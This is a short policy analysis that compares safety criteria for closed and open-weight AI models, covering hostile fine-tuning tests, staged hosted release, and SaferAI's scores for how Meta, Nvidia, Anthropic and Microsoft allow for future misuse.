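| Usual criterion | Evidence from a closed developer | Equivalent for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | Attacks on the live service, with filters on | Capability tests after hostile fine-tuning |
| Weight security | Protection for as long as the model is in use | Protection until a recorded decision to publish |
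| Usage monitoring | Review of activity on the service | Regular searches for harmful modified copies, with published results |
| Withdrawal | Ability to suspend the model | A period as a hosted service before the weights come out |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Payments, followed by repairs | Payments before publication, while repairs still reach everyone |

Searching for modified copies is realistic, since researchers have already done it. A firm can learn what people did with its last model and use that in deciding about the next one, but it can't stop them. Hosting a model first gives the firm some weeks or months in which it can still withdraw it. If serious misuse turns up in that time, the firm can withhold the weights, but it can't take them back after release. A fair rubric should therefore not give full marks on this line to a dangerous open-weight model, because the difference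 in risk remains however the line is worded.

Hostile fine-tuning tests are limited to the methods and money the team has at the time, but published weights stay available as methods improve and budgets grow. Meta acknowledges in its framework that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse. A closed developer can test again next year and tighten its safeguards, but an open-weight developer has to leave enough safety margin on the day of release. SaferAI scores firms on how they allow for such improvements, and it gave Meta 25% and Nvidia 10%. Anthropic and Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, although they can correct a mistake after release and Meta can't correct one in Llama.
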